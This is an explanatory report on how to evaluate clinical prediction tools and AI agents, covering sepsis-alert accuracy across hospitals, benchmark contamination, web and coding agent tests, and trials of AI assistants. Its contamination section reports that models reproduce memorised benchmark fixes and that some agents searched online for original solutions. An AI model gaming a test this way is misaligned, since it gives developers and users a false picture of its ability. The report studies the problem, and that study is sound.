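The study had a good baseline, because version 1 ran silently on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and version 2's was higher at every site. At the same sensitivity, 7% to 14% of version 1's alerts were correct. Running both versions at every site was essential, because version 1's AUROC at its best site (0.84) was higher than version 2's at its worst (0.82), and comparing only those two results would have made the new version look worse.

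The comparison may slightly favour version 2, because only its alerts were live and could have prompted some of the orders that define sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests any such effect was small.

A more important limit is that every site tuned version 2 on its own past patients before switching it on, so the study tested four locally tuned models on later patients from the same four sites. It can't show how the untuned model would do, or how much of the gain over version 1 came from tuning rather than from the new type of model. Tuttle and colleagues did test the untuned model, but on different patients and with a different scoring method, so their results don't show what tuning adds. A hospital could find out by running the tuned and untuned models for a few months without showing clinicians the output.

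### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

Lyons, Hofford and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance*, looked for the reasons behind version 1's uneven results. They used more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues later obtained the figures for each hospital:

| Hospital | Share with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
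| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A likely reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, which would make the alert least helpful at the hospitals that see the most sepsis.

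Hospitals A and B account for most of this pattern. The correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is −0.80 across all nine hospitals, but −0.21 without those two. The model also did poorly at hospital H, which had an ordinary sepsis rate. The data are good evidence that the model failed at two hospitals with very sick patients, but weak evidence that a hospital's sepsis rate can be used to predict the model's accuracy there. By the formula above, the AUROC at a tenth hospital could be from about 0.49 to 0.82.

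Version 2 also did worse where patients were more complex. Michigan and Oregon supplied data only from large academic centres that take difficult cases, and they had the two lowest AUROCs. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis began in the emergency department, where Wong and colleagues think the model works best. Half of all encounters at these two sites also lasted about five hours or less, and patients who are about to go home are easy to classify as low risk. MetroHealth's AUROC of 0.92 therefore doesn't show that the model is better at spotting sepsis among the sickest patients there.

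A low sepsis rate does not guarantee good results. Only 3.7% of visits to the two county emergency departments in Texas involved sepsis, yet version 1 caught just 14.7% of cases in its six-hour window. Ostermayer and colleagues point out that 59% of the patients were Hispanic and 26% were Black, probably unlike Epic's training data, and say this most likely affected the alert. But they did not report its accuracy for each group, and Wong and colleagues found no sign that version 2 did disproportionately worse for any race or ethnicity. Differences in the definition of sepsis and in the setting are at least equally plausible explanations. Epic did not use Sepsis-3 to develop version 1, and emergency patients have short records when the model first scores them.

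Departments within one hospital can count as separate sites. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* found that 95.1% of the clinical measurements it examined had a statistically significant link with sepsis in the emergency department, but only 37.7% did in intensive care. Part of that gap may come from differences in patient numbers, because weak links are easier to detect in larger groups. The study also found that scores based on fixed points lost accuracy in some departments, while machine learning models were more consistent. A simple baseline that beats a model in one department may therefore do worse than the model in another.

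### A complex model that kept its lead

eCART, the early warning score that won the comparison at Yale New Haven, shows that a complex model can do well far from where its developers built it. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, trained the current version on 901,491 admissions in Illinois. They then tested it at 21 hospitals in Florida, Wisconsin, Connecticut and Rhode Island, first on stored records from nearly 1.8 million admissions. The table gives the AUROC in each of the three health systems:

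| Health system | eCARTv5 (boosted trees) | eCARTv2 (logistic regression) | NEWS (points score) | eCARTv5's lead over NEWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.861 | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.086 |
| R2 | 0.872 | 0.754 | 0.808 | 0.064 |
| R3 | 0.807 | 0.812 | 0.744 | 0.063 |

eCARTv5 beat NEWS at all 21 hospitals. Its lead was also steadier than its accuracy. The AUROC varied by 0.065 between the systems, but the lead over NEWS varied by only 0.023. When patients are harder to predict, both scores suffer, so a gain over a baseline can carry over to a new site better than the accuracy figure does. In a further test on 205,946 newer admissions to the same hospitals, the lead was between 0.059 and 0.087.

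The comparison with the older regression model is less clear. The paper reports that eCARTv5 had the highest AUROC at every hospital, yet the regression had a slightly higher AUROC in the largest system as a whole. Both can be true, because a system-wide AUROC also compares patients at one hospital with patients at another. In the newer data from that system, the AUROC was 0.817 for eCARTv5 and 0.774 for the regression.

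Differences in record-keeping may have contributed to the low result in R3. The model's most important input is the patient's fastest breathing rate over the past 24 hours, and R3's staff apparently recorded breathing rates less often. But NEWS also did worst there, so R3's patients may simply have been harder to predict.

Churpek and colleagues also checked whether the score performs the same on stored records as in live use. For 162,335 stays, they calculated it both live and afterwards. The AUROC was 0.817 live and 0.825 afterwards, perhaps because staff had since corrected or backdated some entries. The difference is small, but it would favour any tool tested only on stored records. As with the Yale comparison, some of the team had an interest in eCART's success, so a test by an unconnected group would be stronger evidence.

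### Why no test settles the matter for good

Developers often call a model "validated" after one successful outside test. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that no number of tests can justify the word.

Patients differ from place to place. Researchers tested one model for predicting COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range for a new group was 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths in a new group could range from about a quarter of what the model predicted to nearly double.

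Measurements also differ between sites. A model trained to detect hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random part of its own data. When researchers compared patients who had fractures with similar patients who didn't, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. The model had relied largely on how the hospital handled its patients, which would differ at another hospital.

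Finally, the conditions in which a tool is used change over time. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% did. Its AUROC did not steadily decline, so a hospital that tracked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Change can also be sudden. When the pandemic began, alerts from Epic's sepsis model jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. A successful tool can also make its own predictions wrong, because staff who act on a warning may prevent the event it predicted.

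Even if no tool could ever earn the label, some tools have better evidence than others. A model that has done well at dozens of varied hospitals is a much safer choice than one with a single good result. The practical advice is to test at many sites, repeat the test locally before using the tool, keep checking it afterwards, and update it when its predictions drift. A performance claim should also include the place and date of the test, as in "an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan between November 2024 and March 2025".

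A model's score can fall at a new site because of differences in the patients rather than a flaw in the model. In a test of 104 models of heart disease, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the drop came from the outside patients being more alike, which makes them harder for any model to rank. A baseline tested on the same patients would have the same difficulty, so an evaluator can compare the two to tell whether the model has lost its advantage or the patients are harder to rank.

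### What counts as a site for an agent

An agent used in a new codebase or company faces different tools and rules as well as different data. One retailer's refund tool may need only an order number, while another's needs two approvals and a reason code. For a web agent, each website counts as a separate test site, and a redesign can make a familiar website almost a new one.

How different the test has to be depends on what the developer claims. *AI Agents That Matter* distinguishes four levels of generality and reviews 17 benchmarks to see whether each one held back the right material:

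| What the agent should handle | What the test should hold back | Benchmarks that did |
|---|---|---|
| One task under fixed conditions, such as school maths problems | New examples of the same kind | 1 of 1 |
| One task as conditions change, such as booking flights | Examples from changed conditions, such as a redesigned website | 3 of 6 |
| Any task in one field, such as web browsing | Whole tasks the developer has not seen | 1 of 8 |
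| Tasks in any field | Whole fields | 0 of 2 |

These counts include benchmarks whose developers only planned to hold material back, so they overstate how many had done so. The review dates from 2024, and several newer benchmarks do better.

The paper's example is WebArena, which tests web agents on copies of six websites, including a copy of Reddit, and had no held-out tasks. The top agent, STeP, completed 35.8% of the tasks, over 10 points more than the next best, using rules its developers had written for those particular tasks. To find a user's profile, for instance, it added a fixed ending to the web address, which would stop working if the site changed its addresses. If a task uses 30 such rules and each has a 1% chance of failing, the agent will fail about 26% of the time.

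STeP's design made sense because its developers wanted to handle tasks known in advance, but the score would mislead a company that wanted an agent for its own website.

### When the model has seen the answers

A task that is new to an agent's developer can already be in the training data of the agent's language model. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines contamination as exposure to evaluation material before testing. Once a bug report, its fix and its tests are on the public web, they may enter a model's training text. The model can then reproduce a fix that it might not have been able to produce otherwise.

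The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from SWE-bench, which took its tasks from public fixes in 12 well-known Python projects. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues report in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) that OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Every leading model OpenAI had tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI also found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited. In July it stopped recommending the successor, SWE-Bench Pro, after estimating that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Anthropic instead screens for tasks that its model seems to have memorised and leaves them out of the headline score (*SWE Atlas*, 2026).

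Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, estimated how much an agent's familiarity with a codebase adds to its score. They disguised the SWE-bench Verified codebases without changing what the code did. They reworded the bug reports, reordered functions and rewrote the code near each bug. They also renamed files and functions, so an agent saw "LedgerSuite" instead of "QuerySet". The bugs and the tests that decided success stayed the same.

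The disguise lowered the success rates of four models by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming had the largest effect. The agents also took more steps, mostly to navigate the code. To check whether the disguise had simply made the work harder, Chen and colleagues applied it to tasks created after the models' release. Success rates on those tasks stayed about the same, although the agents again needed more steps. The drop on the older tasks therefore probably occurred because the disguise made familiar tasks unfamiliar.

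The experiment can't fully separate an agent's memory of a particular fix from its general knowledge of a famous project. Using general knowledge isn't cheating, but the agent will have neither advantage on a company's private codebase, so a score that depends on either will overstate what it can do there.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model small parts of a bug report, without access to the code, to test what it had memorized. More than 65% of the tasks showed signs of leakage. That figure includes cases in which the model named the right file, which it might do using only general information about the project. For more than 18% of the tasks, the model reproduced part of the actual fix or test, which is much stronger evidence of leakage.

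Contamination distorts some comparisons more than others. If an agent and a single model call use the same model, both can benefit from answers it memorized. A comparison with human programmers is less fair, because they haven't seen the answers.

Public tasks aren't always contaminated to this degree. *SWE Atlas* compared agents' successful solutions to its code-restructuring tasks with the original code and found no word-for-word copying. It also found that agents searched for the original code online in 4 of 210 attempts, all of which still failed.

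### Coding agents on private tasks

Private tasks can reveal differences between models that a public ranking doesn't show. On DeepSWE, a public leaderboard of specially written tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored between 71.4% and 72.3%. Vrdoljak and colleagues tested the same models on 100 new tasks written by engineers who knew the codebases well. No solution had appeared in public, and 76 of the tasks remain private. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3%, GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 40.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash between 32% and 34%. A company that chose the cheapest of the four because their public scores were similar could have ended up with an agent that scored about half as high as Claude Opus 5.5 on the new tasks.

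The new benchmark used tasks chosen to be difficult for current models, partial credit, and a different scaffold, any of which could have widened the gaps. The wider gaps therefore don't show that the weaker models had memorised the DeepSWE tasks, which were also original. Every model ran in the same scaffold, so the results also don't show whether an elaborate agent beats a simple one on code that is new to both.

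The number of codebases matters as well as the number of tasks. Suppose an agent's true gain over a baseline varies between codebases with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the two get different results on about a quarter of the tasks. The margin of error for the average gain is then roughly:

1.96 × √(10² ÷ number of codebases + 50² ÷ number of tasks)

The margin is about 10 points with 500 tasks from five codebases and about 5 points with 500 tasks from 50. The tasks by Vrdoljak and colleagues come from 87 projects, so they sample codebases far better than SWE-bench, which draws on 12, although there are only 100 of them.

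A private test can still be a test at the development site. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, built a benchmark from real sessions with its agents. Its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that public scores often track a model's usefulness in practice only loosely. Cursor's tasks are more demanding, with a median of 181 changed lines, compared with 7 to 10 for two public sets. But Cursor also develops the model it tests, and the tasks come from its own product. The benchmark avoids most contamination and is a good guide to work inside Cursor, but it is not an outside test of how the model would perform with another company's codebase and tools.

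### Web agents on live websites

Testing on live websites is closer to real use than testing on copies, but it can still cover too few sites. WebVoyager, a popular benchmark, uses only 15. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) ran a simple search agent on it, because an agent can complete some tasks through Google Search without navigating the website. A search agent is a useful baseline for any web agent. If it scores nearly as well, the benchmark does little to show whether the web agent can use an unfamiliar website.

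Newer tests cover many more websites. WebRetriever has 1,550 tasks on 800 websites, according to *WebFovea* (2026). With about two tasks per website, it can give a good estimate of an agent's average success across the web, but it can't show how the agent would do on any particular site. A company that wants an agent for its own website needs to test it on dozens of tasks there.

Live websites also change during and after a test. *WebForge* (2026) cites a finding that 12% of a sample of web tasks stopped working within a year. If an agent had completed 70% of all tasks, including 70% of those that later broke, its score would fall to about 62% without any change in the agent. Comparing this year's agent with last year's published baseline would therefore understate the agent's relative performance. Running both in the same week avoids most of this problem.

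*TimeWarp* (2026) tests agents on different versions of the same website, so evaluators don't have to wait for the site to change. They can also repeat the test exactly, which is impossible on the live web, where pages change without notice and some sites block automated visitors. A developer could build the agent on older versions, then test both the agent and the baseline on newer ones.

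## Measuring the gain in real use

A tool can be accurate at every site that tests it and still fail to help the people it is meant for. Suppose 100 patients with sepsis come to an emergency department and an alert flags 60 of them. Doctors have already begun treating 40 of the 60, which leaves 20. Staff notice the alert in time for 15 of these and treat 10 sooner. If earlier treatment saves one in ten of those patients, the alert saves one life. A model that flagged 70 patients would save no more lives if doctors were already treating the extra ten.

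A mediocre alert may still do good if it gets a doctor and a pharmacist to look at the same patient at once. Yasir Tarabichi, who led a trial of Epic's sepsis model, says in Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* that validating a model shows how well it performs, but not whether doctors do better when they have it.

Four designs can help to answer that question. They run here from weakest to strongest:

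| Design | What the team compares | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The tool's hidden output and what staff did without it | Poor accuracy on live cases, or far too many alerts | Staff ignoring the output, or acting on it without benefit |
| Before-and-after comparison | Results before and after the launch | Lasting differences between sites | Anything else that changed around the launch |
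| Staggered introduction | Sites with the tool and sites still waiting for it | Changes that affect every site alike | Changes at some sites only, or better-run sites going first |
| Randomised trial | Groups formed by chance | Systematic differences between the groups | Luck in a small trial, or a different result elsewhere |

### Silent running

Before its trial, MetroHealth ran Epic's model for nine months with the output hidden from staff (Tarabichi 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*). At the proposed threshold, the alert would have gone off fewer than 12 times a day on average. Among patients with a suspected infection, 27% of alerts were for someone who later died or spent at least three days in intensive care.

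In the silent run, the alert came before the first antibiotics in 53.6% of cases, so it could not have sped up treatment in nearly half. The hospital compared the model's results with those of simpler scores, including NEWS, but took the figures for those scores from a study of other patients. Calculating NEWS for its own patients during the same nine months would have given a fairer baseline.

A silent run can also catch faults that tests on stored data miss. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammogram-reading system ran at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The live data there differed enough from the earlier data that the system needed new thresholds.

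Silent running works less well for agents, because each step an agent takes changes what happens next. A company could have a refund agent propose a decision on every request while staff handle the requests as usual. But if the agent would have asked for an order number and the clerk asks for a photograph, the customer responds to the clerk's question, and nobody can tell how the agent's own conversation would have gone. A silent run therefore tests an agent's single decisions, or its first step, much better than it tests a long task.

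### Before-and-after comparisons

The simplest way to look for a benefit is to compare results before and after a launch, but hospitals rarely change just one thing at a time. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* reviews 17 studies of screening by nurses and other staff. In 11 of them, the hospital introduced something else along with the screening, most often a new protocol for treating sepsis. If deaths fell, the protocol may have been the cause.

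A more careful before-and-after study covers COMPOSER, a deep-learning model that alerts nurses to possible sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened without the alert, allowing for the season, longer-term trends and how sick the patients were.

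| | Before | Expected after, without the alert | Actual, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The headline result is a death rate of 9.5%, which is 1.9 points below the expected 11.4%. Only 0.8 points of that difference is a fall from the earlier death rate. The other 1.1 points come from a statistical model's estimate that deaths would otherwise have risen. The 0.8-point fall, give or take about 1.9 points, could easily be chance. The improvement in recommended care is more convincing because it barely depends on the statistical model.

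The fall in deaths was also significant at only one of the two hospitals. Neither hospital kept a group of patients without the alert after the launch, so nobody can check the estimate against what happened to similar patients in the same months.

The definition of sepsis could also make the alert look more effective than it was. The study used Sepsis-3, which relies partly on doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts more orders may add milder cases to the count. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients with sepsis die. If an alert adds 100 milder cases and two of those patients die, the death rate falls from 10% to 9.3%, even if the alert saved no one. In San Diego, the number of patients with sepsis rose from about 7.2 a day to 7.9. But winter infections could explain the rise, and patients were about as sick when they met the definition as earlier patients had been,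 so this bias is only a possibility.

TREWS, another machine learning alert, has an even larger reported effect but weaker evidence. Adams and colleagues followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals and analysed 6,877 with sepsis whom the alert had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a doctor or other provider confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) review this study and eight others in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*.

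All of these patients had the alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones rather than comparing care with and without the alert. Staff may respond faster when a case is clear-cut or the ward is quiet, and those patients might do better anyway. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias. The study is good evidence that patients do better when staff respond quickly, but weak evidence that TREWS saves lives.

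### Staggered introduction

A hospital group that can't install a tool everywhere at once can use the delay to measure its effect. Escobar and colleagues did this in 19 American hospitals with a model that predicts when ward patients will get worse. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed its scores every hour and called the hospital's rapid response team if they were worried.

The study, also in the review by Taj and colleagues, compared two groups of stays that reached the alert threshold: 15,487 at hospitals using the system and 28,462 at hospitals still waiting for it. After adjustment, patients at the hospitals with the system were 16% less likely to die within 30 days. A nationwide improvement in care can't explain that, because it would have helped both groups. But the hospitals didn't get the system in random order, and those with better staff or computer systems may have gone first.

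Assigning the order at random solves much of this problem. The largest sepsis trial to do so tested a very simple alert based on the qSOFA score, which checks for fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The alert went off if a patient had two of the three within 12 hours. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how the researchers divided 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals into nine groups. The alert ran silently on every ward at first, then became visible on another group of wards every two months, in random order.

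Critical Care Reviews summarises the results, which Arabi and colleagues published in 2025. Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with a visible alert died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of patients on other wards. But after adjustment for time and differences between wards, the alert reduced the risk of death by 15%, with a likely range of 7% to 23%.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose deaths are rising because of a pandemic, and an alert prevents 15% of them. Each cell gives the deaths among 1,000 patients:

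| | Months 1–2 | Months 3–4 | Months 5–6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards that switch first | 20, no alert | 34, alert | 51, alert |
| Wards that switch later | 20, no alert | 40, no alert | 51, alert |

Overall, 4.5% of patients with the alert die, compared with 2.7% of those without it, because most patients with the alert arrive later in the pandemic. A fair comparison has to use the same months. In months 3 and 4, the wards with the alert have 34 deaths, 15% fewer than the 40 in the other wards.

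The Saudi trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and COVID-19 affected 11.8% of patients in the alert group and 5.2% in the other group. Adjusting for time was therefore right, and the researchers had planned it in advance. But the whole benefit depends on that adjustment, which could be wrong if the pandemic affected some wards more than others. Some patients in the group without the alert also moved to wards that had it, which would make any benefit look smaller.

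The trial also found possible harms that an evaluation of treatment speed alone would have missed. Patients in the alert group were more likely to start dialysis or a similar kidney treatment (4.5% versus 3.6%), and slightly more of them caught *C. difficile*, a gut infection that often follows antibiotics. Emergency calls for cardiac arrest were also more common, though *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that this may not reflect more cardiac arrests.

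If the adjusted result is right, the alert prevented about one death for every 206 patients screened. In that case, a rule based on three bedside observations has better evidence of saving lives than COMPOSER or TREWS. A hospital considering a complex model should ask how much it would improve on that rule if the same staff responded to both.

### Randomised trials of alerts

The best evidence that Epic's model can help comes from a trial in MetroHealth's emergency department. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues ran it from August to December 2019 and reported it in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (2022). The trial used version 1 of the model, which did badly in Michigan.

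The hospital's software assigned each patient to one of two groups based on the last digit of their internal ID number. In both groups, the model ran and recorded when a patient crossed the threshold. It then showed staff a flag and notified a pharmacist for 285 patients in one group, but did neither for 313 patients in the other.

| | With the alert | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
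| Median days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Died in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) | 0.086 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the alert had no effect. About the same share of patients received antibiotics in both groups, so the alert seems to have sped up treatment without increasing the number of patients treated. The death rate was 3.4 percentage points lower with the alert, but the likely range runs from 7 points lower to slightly higher. The trial would have needed about 800 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 3.4 points.

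The result doesn't contradict the Michigan test, which measured how well the model ranked patients. The MetroHealth study measured what happened when staff in one department used the model with a pharmacist involved. The pharmacists probably contributed, because the median time from ordering antibiotics to giving them fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours, and a better prediction alone wouldn't make a pharmacy work faster.

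For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that the hospital needed Epic's model. A flag based on NEWS, with the same message to the pharmacist, might have worked as well. Tarabichi agrees that the trial did not test the model on its own.

Two features of the trial make it less reliable than its design suggests. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, an Epic employee says the new workflow was effective enough for the trial to end early. Stopping a trial when results look good tends to exaggerate the effect, because good early results are partly luck. The trial also assigned patients by ID number, which is weaker than using a hidden random sequence because anyone who knows the rule can tell which group a patient will join. Taj and colleagues mark down another trial for assigning patients by record number, yet rate this one at low risk of bias. The assignment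 method probably matters little here, because software applied the rule and patients can't choose their ID numbers.

Unlike the MetroHealth trial, a trial by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues in a Thai emergency department compared a machine learning alert with a simple baseline, the conventional rule-based alert. Whole shifts were assigned to one alert or the other. Among patients with sepsis, 68.4% of 256 received antibiotics within an hour with the machine learning alert, compared with 60.1% of 318 with the rule-based alert. The median time to antibiotics was 46 minutes with the machine learning alert and 50 minutes with the rule-based one. Of these sepsis comparisons, this is the fairest test of what machine learning adds, and it found a small gain. Staff knew which alert they had, and the groups ended up unequal in size, so even the four-minute difference is somewhat uncertain.

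Faster or better decisions don't always lead to better health. In one Taiwanese trial of 13,631 hospital patients, software that reads heart tracings raised new diagnoses of a weak heart from 1.1% to 1.5%. Deaths within 30 days were about the same in both groups, though 30 days may be too short to see a benefit. In another trial of 15,965 patients, doctors received a warning when the software judged that a tracing showed a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings, compared with 4.3% in the group without.

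Taj and colleagues review nine studies. All four of the sepsis studies found that care became faster or more complete. Four of the nine studies found fewer deaths, and of those four, only the second Taiwanese trial was randomised. The review excludes alerts based on fixed rules, such as the one in the Saudi trial.

### A tool that beat usual practice

The evidence for a complex tool is stronger in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,915 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support. The AI sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial tested AI as an assistant, since radiologists still read every image.

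Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the full results in January 2026. The table brings them together with earlier results from the same trial:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
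| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the AI group. That group also found more cancers, with no loss of specificity. The baseline was two readers, which many countries would consider a high standard.

Cancers that appear between screenings matter because they include those the screening missed. There were about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did.

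In the trial, AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared before the next screening. Most of the extra cancers must therefore be ones that would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the next screening or later. Many were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests that finding them early was useful, but some might never have caused harm. Results from the next round of screening would help to settle this. The trial also had no group in which a single radiologist read low-risk women's mammograms without AI, so we can't tell how much of the saved work required the AI.

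### What teams with deployed agents compare

Teams that deploy agents seldom have evidence of this quality. Between July and October 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. Only 39% of respondents said they had compared their agent with a non-agent baseline, such as existing software or human work, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

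Few people answered these questions. The percentages are consistent with 12 and 8 people out of 31, the number who answered a related question about evaluation. If 31 people also answered these questions, the true share of teams that make such comparisons could be anywhere from about a quarter to just over half. The sample also leans towards people in the researchers' professional networks.

The process an agent replaces can be hard to measure as a single system. One interviewed company, for example, had built a human resources agent to replace a mixture of staff and older software. But a company can still run the whole old process alongside the agent, as in the invoice example, and compare the results without separating the process into parts.

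Among the respondents who had evaluated alternatives, 83% preferred the agent. This is weak evidence that agents are better, because the survey covered agents that companies had kept. Suppose 100 teams each test an agent against their old software, and the agent wins half the tests. The teams deploy all 50 winners and 10 of the losers. A survey of these 60 deployed agents would find that 50, or 83%, had beaten the old software, even though agents in general were no better.

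The respondents had also built the agents, and each could decide what "prefer" meant. Interviewed teams commonly judged productivity by how long a job took, and some said their agents were ten times faster than people. Speed alone can overstate the labour saved. If an agent finishes an hour's work in five minutes but an expert then spends 20 minutes checking it, the company saves 40 minutes of labour, not 55. If the expert also has to redo one job in three, the average saving falls to 20 minutes.

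Many teams already have the means to measure the gain better. In 15 of the 20 interview cases, the team had no set of test tasks and relied on methods such as user feedback and A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users. An A/B test is a randomised trial if the team assigns users at random and includes the old process as one of the versions.

### Assistants for programmers and support staff

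People can misjudge whether a tool helps even when they use it every day. METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. When AI was allowed, most used a code editor with a built-in assistant.

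For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They needed about 119, yet afterwards they still believed that AI had cut the time to 80. A survey of these programmers would have shown a clear gain, even though AI had slowed them down in the trial. The likely range for the slowdown was wide, from 2% to 39%, and the tools are now well out of date, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason to distrust preferences as evidence.

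METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that it was changing the design. With AI, returning programmers needed about 82 minutes for a task that would take 100 minutes without it, with a likely range of 62 to 109. Newly recruited programmers needed about 96 minutes, with a range of 85 to 109. Both results suggest that AI saves time, but neither rules out a small slowdown.

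The true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. Those are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most, and randomising the remaining tasks can't correct for their absence. An evaluator can avoid this problem by drawing tasks from a company's whole backlog, not just those that workers choose to submit. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long each task took.

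Assistants have done better in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers at a software company that introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to use them. Workers with access resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Inexperienced workers improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced got slightly faster, with slightly lower quality.

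The average gain therefore wouldn't predict the gain at a company whose support staff were mostly veterans. The study also didn't compare the assistant with a simpler tool. If the assistant helped new workers mainly by passing on what good workers usually say, a searchable collection of good workers' best replies might have provided part of the gain.

### Assistants in medicine

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant across 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. The assistant ran in the background, checked what the clinician entered and raised a warning if something looked wrong. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among the clinicians who had the assistant.

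The patients' reports were less clear. At follow-up, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so a study would need a very large number of patients to detect a benefit from their reports. OpenAI, whose model the assistant used, helped run the study, so an independent trial would be more convincing.

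Results have been worse when members of the public use a chatbot to decide what to do about an illness. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or whatever source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

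When the researchers gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people who didn't use them. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick out the right suggestion from the models' replies. A company that had tested only the models would have expected a large gain over ordinary search that its users wouldn't have seen. The study used GPT-4o and other models of its generation, and newer ones may ask better questions, but only a test with real users can show whether they do.

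Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well without them. In 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of written diagnostic cases and randomly gave half of the doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. But the researchers had written its prompt carefully, so a busy doctor might not get the same results, and the cases did not involve examining a patient.

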